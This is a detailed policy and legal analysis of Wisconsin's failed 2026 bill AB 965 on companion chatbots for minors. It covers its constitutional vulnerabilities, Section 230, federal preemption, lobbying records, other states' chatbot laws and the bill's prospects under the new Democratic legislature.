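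A rule for children has a stronger justification than the Minnesota law, which protected adults too. Wisconsin could have improved its chances in court by forbidding a chatbot to assist a child's suicide or to urge that particular child towards it. That wording would still let a chatbot discuss *Romeo and Juliet*. The same condition in the bill covered drinking, drugs and disordered eating, where the link between a reply and a death is usually weaker and a court would demand more evidence.

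EPIC's *(Maryland) H.B. 952*, testimony from the Electronic Privacy Information Center on a similar bill, offers another reason to begin with self-harm. EPIC advised Maryland legislators to regulate outputs that operators would probably disown, such as those encouraging suicide. A company is unlikely to claim in court that such a reply is its own expression. EPIC also warned against rules on outputs that merely "relate to" self-harm, since such rules would cover replies that discourage it. AB 965 already followed that advice by using the word "encouraging". That wording favours one viewpoint, but a court might accept this more readily than a ban on the whole subject.

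The condition on harming others and illegal activity raised a problem under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets a state punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot that praises graffiti would not meet that test. But in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on "encouraging" illegal immigration by reading the verb narrowly to mean soliciting or helping with a specific offence. A court could have read AB 965 the same way, but the bill would not have needed that narrow reading if it had said "soliciting or assisting a crime".

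The law on mental health services is less certain. States license therapists, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a general category with less protection. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), it ruled for a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as applied to talk therapy. NetChoice (2026), a complaint against a Minnesota law on warnings for social media users, quotes *Chiles* for the principle that no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices". A state can probably stop a company from passing off software as a licensed therapist, because that is deceptive. Forbidding any conversation that resembles counselling is much riskier legally.

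The condition on validation was the weakest, because an official or a jury would have had to decide what was accurate in disputes about religion, history or politics. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that speech loses protection just because it is false. FIRE makes a similar objection to New York's S 5668, which it calls a broad misinformation bill. S 5668 would fine chatbot providers for "misleading" or "harmful" replies that injure a user. Wisconsin would have had a narrower rule to defend if its bill had left out the words about accuracy.

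The engagement condition regulated content the least of the six, since no particular reply would have violated it. On its own, it might have faced only intermediate scrutiny. But it referred to the other five conditions, so a court that struck down one of those would also have had to remove the corresponding part of the engagement condition.

All six conditions would also have held operators responsible even if they had tried to prevent the reply and, from 2027, even if they did not know the user was a child. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it, because cautious booksellers would otherwise stock only books they had inspected. AB 965 would have given operators a similar reason to block every mention of suicide or sex. A duty to test and to correct known faults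 would have partly answered this objection.

The other problem was vagueness. A law is void if ordinary people must guess what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when the law affects speech. CCIA argued that the three-part definition was too vague. EPIC, which supports regulating chatbots, gave the Maryland legislators other examples of vague terms, including "social needs" and outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses". It noted that even a forecast of warm weather pleases some people and disappoints others. AB 965 used neither phrase. Its "emotion-based questions" referred to what a chatbot asks, which is easier to judge than how a user will feel. In its Texas order, the Fifth Circuit also noted that the Constitution has never required perfect clarity.

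Wisconsin's statutes are generally severable, so a court can remove an invalid provision and leave the rest in force. A judge could have struck the validation condition and kept the one on explicit material. But every condition depended on the definition, so if a court had found the definition unconstitutional, nothing in the bill could have operated. Attaching the strongest conditions to a broader, simpler definition of a chatbot would have protected them from that result.

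### The defence that the rule governs product design

The states' best defence is that a chatbot law regulates how a company builds a product, just as other laws regulate cars and toys. Judge Conway's ruling supports this argument. She declined to call the chatbot's output speech. She separately held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving characters human mannerisms, and providing no way to report a problem or exclude indecent content.

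Kentucky has taken the same approach. Its suit against Character.AI alleges that the design elicits emotional attachment and blurs the line between real and simulated relationships, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted much of an injunction against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on how online services handle children's data. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) calls the ruling a setback for NetChoice, which had until then blocked the entire law.

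The defence failed in Arkansas, where Act 901 forbade social media platforms to use designs, algorithms or features that they knew could have harmful effects. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked the act, finding that it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). A judge would probably have noticed that AB 965 was similar. Both measures regulated design but defined a bad design by its results, and a chatbot's harmful results are mostly things it says.

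To use the defence well, a drafter has to name features that an inspector can identify without judging what the chatbot says. A bill could require companies to switch off memory by default, limit session length, stop unsolicited notifications at night and provide a button to report a reply. A ban on claiming to be human is a less clear case, though states have long forbidden companies to deceive customers about what they are selling. These rules would have made AB 965 easier to defend but done less about the conversations that most worried its authors, so the bill would still have needed a narrow rule on self-harm that could survive strict scrutiny.

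Requiring companies to give warnings instead also carries legal risk, because the First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak. In 2025, a federal court blocked a Colorado law that required warnings for young social media users, according to NetChoice's Minnesota complaint, and Colorado has appealed. A plain statement that the user is talking to software is probably safer than a warning about disputed health effects, because courts have long been more willing to let states require brief, factual and uncontroversial information about a product.

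### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue the author but usually not Facebook. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so a company could have raised it as a defense if a family or the state sued under AB 965.

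A Section 230 defense probably would not have worked. The section covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's operator trains the model, or at least deploys it, and the model composes the reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said the same. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case.

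The position is less clear when other people supply part of the output. A user of a character app may have written the character's description, including its cruelty or its interest in romance, and a search assistant may repeat a web page almost word for word. An operator could claim protection for that contribution, but would have more trouble claiming it for the model's reply to a particular child or for a design choice such as sending messages at bedtime. Arguing that the words are the operator's own protected speech would also weaken its claim that they came from someone else.

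### The December 2025 executive order

Congress can override state law by passing a statute, which is called preemption, but a president cannot do so merely by signing an executive order. President Donald Trump's order of 11 December 2025 instead put pressure on states by directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". *Wisconsin Republicans And Democrat Unite To Defend State AI Authority* (Podeszwa, 2026) reports that this money included broadband funding.

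The order asked the president's advisers to draft a national law that would override state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful state protections for child safety. The parts on lawsuits and funding contain no such exception, so Wisconsin could still have faced a suit or a funding dispute over AB 965 even if the proposed federal law did not override it. A suit would have needed an existing legal ground. One ground the order suggests is that state laws may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but AB 965 applied only to children who live in Wisconsin, which would have weakened that argument.

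Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, opposed this approach before and after the order. In April 2026 he asked Wisconsin's members of Congress to reject a national framework that the White House published on 20 March. He said the framework would preempt state AI laws and bar states from regulating AI development or holding AI companies accountable for harm to residents (Office of Governor Tony Evers, *Gov. Evers Sends Letter to Wisconsin's Congressional Delegation*, 2026). He recalled that the Senate had voted almost unanimously in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

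The Wisconsin laws that Evers defended cover political advertisements made with AI, virtual child sexual abuse material, and deepfakes used to harass people. They mainly restrict what a person does with AI. AB 965 would have regulated the companies that make and run the systems, so it was more exposed to a federal ban on state rules for developers than any law Wisconsin had already enacted.

### Wisconsin legislators on state authority

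In the summer of 2026 the dispute turned to the Great American AI Act, a bill in Congress that would limit states' power to regulate the training of large language models. More than 200 state legislators, including five from Wisconsin, signed a letter against it, warning that its "broad preemption provisions" would freeze state laws. Representative Clinton Anderson of Beloit, the only Democrat among the five, told Wisconsin Public Radio that AI had not yet become "a horrible partisan issue" in the state, as Podeszwa reported on 3 July.

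Representative Adam Neylon, a Republican from the Pewaukee area and vice chair of a legislative study committee on AI in healthcare, took much the same position on the programme. He did not want a patchwork of state laws, but said Congress should not be "tying the hands" of legislators closest to the issue. Both he and Anderson supported a national standard. Anderson objected in particular to letting the administration arbitrarily decide which laws it disliked and then hold broadband money hostage.

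Their position leaves room for a federal minimum that states may exceed, but it is harder to reconcile with the single national rule that companies want when they complain about a patchwork of state laws. How the Great American AI Act would have affected a bill like AB 965 also depends on what counts as regulating training. A time limit on a child's conversations regulates how a company offers its product. But a company could meet a requirement that a model be incapable of encouraging self-harm partly by training the model differently, so it could argue that the requirement regulates training.

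### The federal chatbot bills

Congress has also considered rules for chatbots and minors. The GUARD Act, led by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is stricter than AB 965 in its central provision, which would ban under-18s from AI companions. It would also require age verification and regular disclosure that the user is not talking to a human, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, ten times Wisconsin's maximum. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, and members of both parties introduced a House version the same day, according to Duball in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

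The committee vote was unanimous, but some senators had doubts. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, raised privacy and security concerns about the age checks. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted for the bill but said it needed revision, according to the Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026). The same article reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that the definition of a companion would cover an airline's service bot programmed to sound sympathetic.

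Cruz's own bill gives parents tools to control a child's use and bans targeted advertising to minors. It covers chatbots generally but exempts customer service, internal research and educational services, so Marshall's maths tutor would clearly have been exempt. Because the bill mostly adds controls instead of forbidding speech, it would also be easier to defend under *Brown*. The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so the GUARD Act's ban on companions would face the same objections as AB 965, and the government would have fewer arguments that the ban is narrowly tailored.

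A third measure, the Youth AI Privacy Act, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in early August 2026, according to EPIC. Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The GUARD Act would let Wisconsin pass its own law if that law were "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal one. AB 965 would have met that standard in giving families a right to sue, but failed it in letting companies offer children companions that satisfied the six conditions, which the federal law would ban. If Congress passed the GUARD Act, a new Wisconsin bill would be most useful on matters the federal law doesn't cover, such as paying families' legal fees or requiring operators to test how general assistants behave with children.

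## Why the Wisconsin bill died while other states passed laws

AB 965 died because the Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology, and AI never voted on it. The official record contains no explanation. The bill arrived late in the session, and no lobbying organisation had registered in favour of it. The Senate let three other bills regulating technology companies lapse that spring. Most of the states that passed chatbot laws in 2026 settled for disclosures, crisis procedures and limits on sexual content, which a company can put in place without proving that its chatbot is incapable of harm.

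### From the hearing to 23 March

Franklin and Alex Joers, a Democrat, offered Assembly Amendment 1 on 5 February, a day after industry groups had attacked the bill as too broad. The amendment was the first sign of Democratic involvement in the Assembly, where the bill's authors were all Republicans. The Wisconsin Legislature's history of AB 965 records no vote on the amendment, so the text that expired in March was the one Marshall had criticised in February.

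The last entry in that history is "Failed to pass pursuant to Senate Joint Resolution 1688", which runs together the resolution's number, 1, and the journal page number, 688. Senate Joint Resolution 1, in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Enrolled Joint Resolution*, set the calendar for the 2025–26 session and made 17 to 19 March 2026 the last days for general business. Bills that had not passed by then lapsed, so no legislator had to vote against AB 965 or explain a decision to drop it.

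The practical deadline came a month earlier. The Assembly adjourned in February, according to the Madison newspaper Isthmus, and its last scheduled floor day that month was the 19th. Franklin introduced the bill on 29 January, which left 21 days for a hearing, a committee vote and a vote of the full Assembly.

The calendar alone cannot explain why AB 965 stopped, because another bill on a similar schedule passed the Assembly. Brill introduced AB 957, on internet crimes against children, on the same day that Franklin introduced AB 965. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 957* (2026), AB 957 had its hearing on 3 February, its committee acted on 11 February and the Assembly passed it on 19 February. AB 965 had its hearing on 4 February, only one day after AB 957.

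The committee may have had other priorities or run out of time before voting on AB 965. The Wisconsin Legislature's history of AB 959, the bill on AI's legal status that the same committee heard on 4 February, shows no committee vote either. If that is why AB 965 stalled, the arguments against it mattered less than they seemed to at the hearing.

The Senate version, SB 939, also failed. PolicyRisk's *WI SB939 2025* (2026) lists no action between the bill's referral to the Committee on Utilities, Technology and Tourism on 6 February and its failure on 23 March. The committee held a hearing on 4 March on several other bills about children and the internet. Even if the Senate had passed SB 939 in March, the Assembly would have had to return for an extraordinary session to agree to it.

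### What the lobbying register shows

The state's register, *Legislative Efforts*, lists six organisations for AB 965, none of which registered in favour. TechNet and the Wisconsin Civil Justice Council registered against the bill. Meta, the Entertainment Software Association and the Wisconsin chapter of the National Association of Social Workers chose "other", and the Wisconsin Insurance Alliance did not disclose a position.

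The chatbot bill had only two registered opponents. The app-store bill, AB 962, had 11, including Apple, Google and NetChoice, according to *Legislative Efforts*. The Assembly passed AB 962 on 19 February even though nine of them had registered by then. The number of opponents therefore does not explain why AB 962 reached the floor and the chatbot bill never left committee.

AB 962 had two registered supporters, Meta and Wisconsin Family Action. Meta had a commercial reason to support the bill, because it would have made Apple's and Google's app stores verify ages and pass the result to apps such as Instagram. No company stood to gain in the same way from AB 965. Registered support may have mattered mainly as a sign that somebody was asking the committee's chair and the Assembly's leaders to schedule a vote.

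The register is a limited source for such an argument. It covers only organisations that employ lobbyists, so it omits Chamber of Progress, which testified against AB 965, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which signed the coalition letter. It would also omit a group of parents who wrote to their representatives. The register does not record what lobbyists said to legislators. Meta's entry lists a communication about the bill on 4 February, the day of the hearing, but not its content.

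"Other" can mean several things. On AB 962, the Wisconsin Cable Communications Association chose it and added that it was "seeking a technical amendment". On AB 965, the social workers chose it but wrote that they strongly supported efforts to stop chatbots from claiming they can diagnose mental disorders or provide psychotherapy. Meta and the Entertainment Software Association left no comment on AB 965, so they may have wanted changes or only been monitoring the bill.

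The social workers registered on 20 March, the day after the last floor period ended, which was too late to help. Their comment also described a narrower rule than the bill's. They objected to false claims of professional ability, whereas AB 965 would have barred a chatbot from offering mental health services to a child at all. If the bill's authors had consulted the social workers before the hearing, they might have gained an expert supporter and a condition that was easier to defend in court.

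### The session's other online-safety bills

AB 965 was one of several children's online safety bills that legislators introduced on 29 January. The table shows how far five of them advanced.

| Bill | Subject | Committee vote | Assembly vote | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 957 | Investigating internet crimes against children | 12–1 | 97–0 | Passed 33–0 |
| AB 961 | Warning labels on explicit content | 7–2 | 61–34 | Hearing, no vote |
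| AB 962 | Age checks by app stores | 5–4 | 58–37 | Hearing, no vote |
| AB 963 | Minors' social media accounts | 6–3 | 60–35 | Hearing, no vote |
| AB 965 | Companion chatbots | None | None | No hearing on SB 939 |

Governor Evers signed AB 957 on 8 April as 2025 Wisconsin Act 216. Representative Jill Billings, a Democrat who wrote the bill with Brill, said in WisPolitics' *Statement on four bills receiving public hearings* that AB 957 and its partner, AB 958, would give the state's Department of Justice four new positions to investigate internet crimes against children.

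The Senate passed both on 17 March, its last floor day, according to *Senate Holds Final Floor Day* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm Hamilton Consulting. The Senate also passed AB 964, on subpoenas in cases of child sexual extortion, and AB 966, which required the department to run a public awareness campaign. All four bills gave a state agency staff, powers or a task. The three that stalled in the Senate would have regulated how private companies run their services. AB 965 would have done the same, and would probably have met the same resistance if it had reached the Senate.

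The chatbot bill's private right of action may not have killed it. The Senate passed AB 923, which let victims of sexual extortion sue, by voice vote the same day. But the defendants in those cases would be extortionists, who have no trade association to lobby against the bill. The vote therefore shows that the Senate was willing to create a new right to sue, but not that it would have created one against OpenAI.

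The three stalled bills lost some of their early support. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 961* (2026) shows that seven coauthors, all Democrats, withdrew between 5 and 19 February. Goeben, the bills' lead author, replaced the text of each bill with a substitute amendment on the day the Assembly passed it. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 962* (2026) shows that Joers had offered his own substitute, and the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 963* (2026) shows that two Democrats did the same. Both parties wanted to act on children's use of technology but disagreed about how.

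Some Democrats still voted for the final versions. Republicans held 54 of the Assembly's 99 seats, so at least four Democrats voted for AB 962, which received 58 votes, and at least seven voted for AB 961, which received 61. Franklin, who also coauthored AB 963, therefore had reason to think a chatbot bill could win votes from both parties if the committee sent it to the floor.

A bill could have majority support in the Senate and still not get a vote. Hamilton Consulting describes a Republican "Rule of 17", under which a bill needed 17 Republican votes to reach the floor. Republicans had 18 senators, so two of them could block a bill by objecting. The leaders set the rule aside on 17 March for a bill on online sports betting, which nine Republicans opposed, and for one on payments to student athletes. They could presumably have done the same for children's online safety if they had considered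 it as urgent.

Legal risk is another plausible reason for the Senate's inaction. Isthmus reports that federal judges struck down age-verification laws in Louisiana and Texas in 2025, and that NetChoice told Wisconsin legislators that Goeben's social media bill contained "at least two independent First Amendment violations". The American Civil Liberties Union's Wisconsin branch also opposed her bills. Senator Kelda Roys, a Democrat with a rival bill on social media, told the newspaper she had wanted to ban all advertising to minors on those sites but had concluded from court rulings that such a ban would not hold up in court.

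### The 2024 chatbot bill

An earlier Wisconsin bill shows that lighter duties would not have been enough to get AB 965 passed. In February 2024, Senator Mark Spreitzer and three other Democrats introduced a bill requiring a disclaimer when people interact with generative AI that simulates conversation. It did not regulate the AI's replies and would have been simple to follow. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 1072* (2024), it went to a committee on 26 February, had no recorded hearing and failed on 15 April.

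The 2024 bill's Democratic authors were in the minority and had started even later in the session than Franklin did. But the bill had some Republican cosponsors, including Representatives Elijah Behnke and Jerry O'Connor, who co-authored AB 965 two years later. Spreitzer became a sponsor of SB 939, and Joers, who had cosponsored the 2024 bill, worked with Franklin on the amendment. Chatbot legislation had supporters from both parties in both sessions, but each time they introduced it too late to rewrite it after a hearing and try again.

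### How many states passed laws

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Public Citizen's tracker, which focuses on children, listed six bills as enacted by 20 May, in Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. California's Adam's Law and New York's ban on companions for minors on social media platforms bring the count to at least eight. The final number is probably higher, because bills in Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Tennessee had passed both chambers by May.

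However, the same tracker marks 38 entries as failed in 2026, more than six for every one enacted. They include bills in Florida, Missouri and Oklahoma, where legislators introduced four or five bills in each state and passed none. Wisconsin's result was therefore common. But a failed bill does not always mean that a state rejected the idea, because legislators often introduce several competing bills and pass only one, as Iowa's did.

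Public Citizen also grades each bill by what it would protect minors from. Of the bills that had passed or failed by May, it graded 15 as protecting minors from "extreme harms", and four of those became law. It graded another 21 as protecting them from "manipulative features", in some cases unless a parent agreed otherwise, and only Washington's became law. Georgia's law and a failed New Mexico bill, which cover some manipulative features, are in neither count.

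The difference suggests that a rule against chatbots encouraging suicide is easier to pass than one against chatbots acting affectionate. However, the numbers are small and the grades are approximate. Public Citizen puts AB 965 in the "extreme harms" group and California's AB 1064 in the other group, although the two bills had nearly the same six conditions.

AB 965's narrower scope was evidently not enough to get it passed. Party control does not explain why other states passed laws and Wisconsin did not. Republicans control the legislatures of Georgia, Idaho and Iowa, and Democrats control those of Oregon and Washington. *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports that the Trump administration's request to Congress to spare state child-safety laws made it easier for states controlled by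 either party to act. That request applied equally to Wisconsin.

### What Nebraska, Oregon and Washington settled for

Nebraska's legislators chose one of the less demanding of several approaches. They passed LB 525, which had absorbed the bill that Google supported. LB 939, which Public Citizen classes as protecting minors from manipulative features, failed, as did LB 1083, which would have required companies to have a child safety plan. Nebraska made a substantial concession to get a law in the same year, since the experiments on adults suggest that a warm, humanlike manner is what makes people attached to a chatbot.

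Oregon passed SB 1546, which also addresses extreme harms, even though its constitution limits regular sessions in even-numbered years to 35 days. That weakens the excuse that Wisconsin had too little time. A legislature can pass a chatbot bill quickly if legislative leaders prioritize it and its sponsors settle the main disputes before the session starts.

Washington went further than the other two. Its law, HB 2225, is the only one of the six that Public Citizen credits without qualification with protecting minors from manipulative features. Much of what it requires is still procedural. According to the MultiState newsletter, Washington requires chatbots to remind users every three hours of a long conversation that they are talking to AI. The newsletter also lists common elements of the year's bills, including restrictions on sexual content, rules against simulating a romance with a child,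 and help for users who express thoughts of self-harm.

Companies can comply with most of these requirements and still serve teenagers. AB 965 had no disclosure rule or crisis procedure, and it let minors use a chatbot only if it met a standard that perhaps no chatbot could meet. Opponents therefore had reason to call it a ban, and legislators who wanted to do something had no smaller measure to fall back on. An amendment that kept the prohibition on encouraging self-harm, added a crisis procedure and dropped the rest would have resembled the laws that other states passed.

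Less demanding laws also protect children less, so a legislator could reasonably have held out for a stricter bill. But Wisconsin ended the session with no chatbot law, so its children did not get even these limited protections.

### California's second attempt

California passed a stronger law than Nebraska's by returning to the subject after Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In 2026, Bauer-Kahan's AB 2023 was moving through the Assembly in parallel with SB 1119 in the Senate. SB 1119 became Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September with 12 other bills on children's safety online, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Lecher names Bauer-Kahan as an author of the law, so she secured many of her aims through the Senate's bill.

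OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The main difference from AB 1064 is that Adam's Law does not make children's access depend on a perfect record, which addressed Newsom's objection to the earlier bill.

OpenAI had already voluntarily included alerts about acute distress in its parental controls, similar to one of the law's main duties, so supporting the law was less of a sacrifice than it may seem. The law would also require its competitors to bear similar costs. OpenAI's support was still politically useful because it made it harder for other companies to argue that no chatbot could comply.

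Timing also helped California. The Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) notes that Newsom signed the bills weeks after Meta's settlement with the states. In March, juries in New Mexico and California found Meta liable for harming children. Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Isthmus that those verdicts gave states' age-verification proposals a "political tailwind". But they came too late to help any Wisconsin bill that session, because the Assembly had already adjourned.

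### Wisconsin after the November election

Online safety became an issue in the race to succeed Evers. The Republican candidate, Congressman Tom Tiffany, told Isthmus that as governor he would support "commonsense age verification requirements for app providers and parental consent protections". These measures are similar to those in AB 962 and would not regulate the chatbots themselves.

David Crowley, the Democratic candidate and Milwaukee County Executive, did propose rules for chatbots in a campaign press release of 13 October, which Urban Milwaukee published as *David Crowley Announces Artificial Intelligence Policy Plan*. He promised to restrict AI companion apps for children under 13, require clear disclosures on chatbots designed to form emotional bonds, and forbid chatbots from posing as doctors, therapists or other licensed professionals. He also accused Tiffany of casting the deciding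 vote for a bill that would stop states from regulating AI, and of missing a House vote on protecting children from chatbots.

The age limit is the weakest part of the plan because it would cover only children under 13. Juliana Peralta, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, whose cases prompted the Wisconsin bill, were 13, 14 and 16 when they died. The limit would no longer have applied to any of them. ChatGPT's terms already set a minimum age of 13, but a legal limit at that age would still let the state act against companies that ignored younger children.

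The other two chatbot proposals would protect users of any age, so operators could follow them without checking ages. They are also among the easiest rules to defend under the First Amendment. The ban on posing as a therapist is almost exactly what the social workers' association requested in March. The disclosure rule would cover chatbots "designed" to form emotional bonds, so it has the same gap as other definitions based on a company's intention.

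Crowley would also let parents sue platforms whose design choices or recommendations harm a child, including by promoting suicide. He listed that right separately from his proposals on chatbots, so it is unclear whether it would cover a chatbot's replies. If it applied only to social media, a family like the Raines could not sue under it.

Crowley won by more than eight points on 3 November, and Democrats took both chambers (Shafer, 2026, *BREW WAVE*). From January they will have majorities of 18 to 15 in the Senate and 53 to 46 in the Assembly. The result ends a period of Republican power in state government that began with Scott Walker's election as governor in 2010 (Carloni, 2026, *Democrats take control of Wisconsin government with a backlog of policy priorities*). A chatbot bill will have to compete with the Democrats' backlog of policy priorities for time in committee and on the floor.

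The new leaders have shown some interest in the subject. Dianne Hesselbein, the next Senate majority leader, and Greta Neubauer, the next Assembly speaker, both sponsored a 2026 bill requiring mental health warnings on social media. Their Republican partners included Jacque and Brill, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 933* (2026). Roys's bill, which she described in *Roys Testifies to Protect Wisconsinites From Tech Exploitation* (2026), would have banned algorithms designed to addict children and advertising targeted at them. Crowley's plan contains similar measures, so the Democrats may begin with social media and take up chatbots later.

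A Democratic majority does not guarantee a chatbot law, because two Democratic defections would defeat a bill that all Senate Republicans opposed. Some Republicans may vote for a bill, since Jacque and Quinn cosponsored AB 965 and several Assembly Republicans have supported chatbot bills in two successive sessions. Their support could depend on whether the bill keeps the under-18 limit and the families' right to sue from Franklin's version.

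AB 965 does not carry over to the new Legislature, which first meets on 4 January 2027, so any chatbot bill will need a new number, new sponsors and a new hearing. Legislators who introduce one in the first months of the two-year session could hold a hearing, revise the text in response to objections and hold another hearing, which Franklin and Joers had no time to do.
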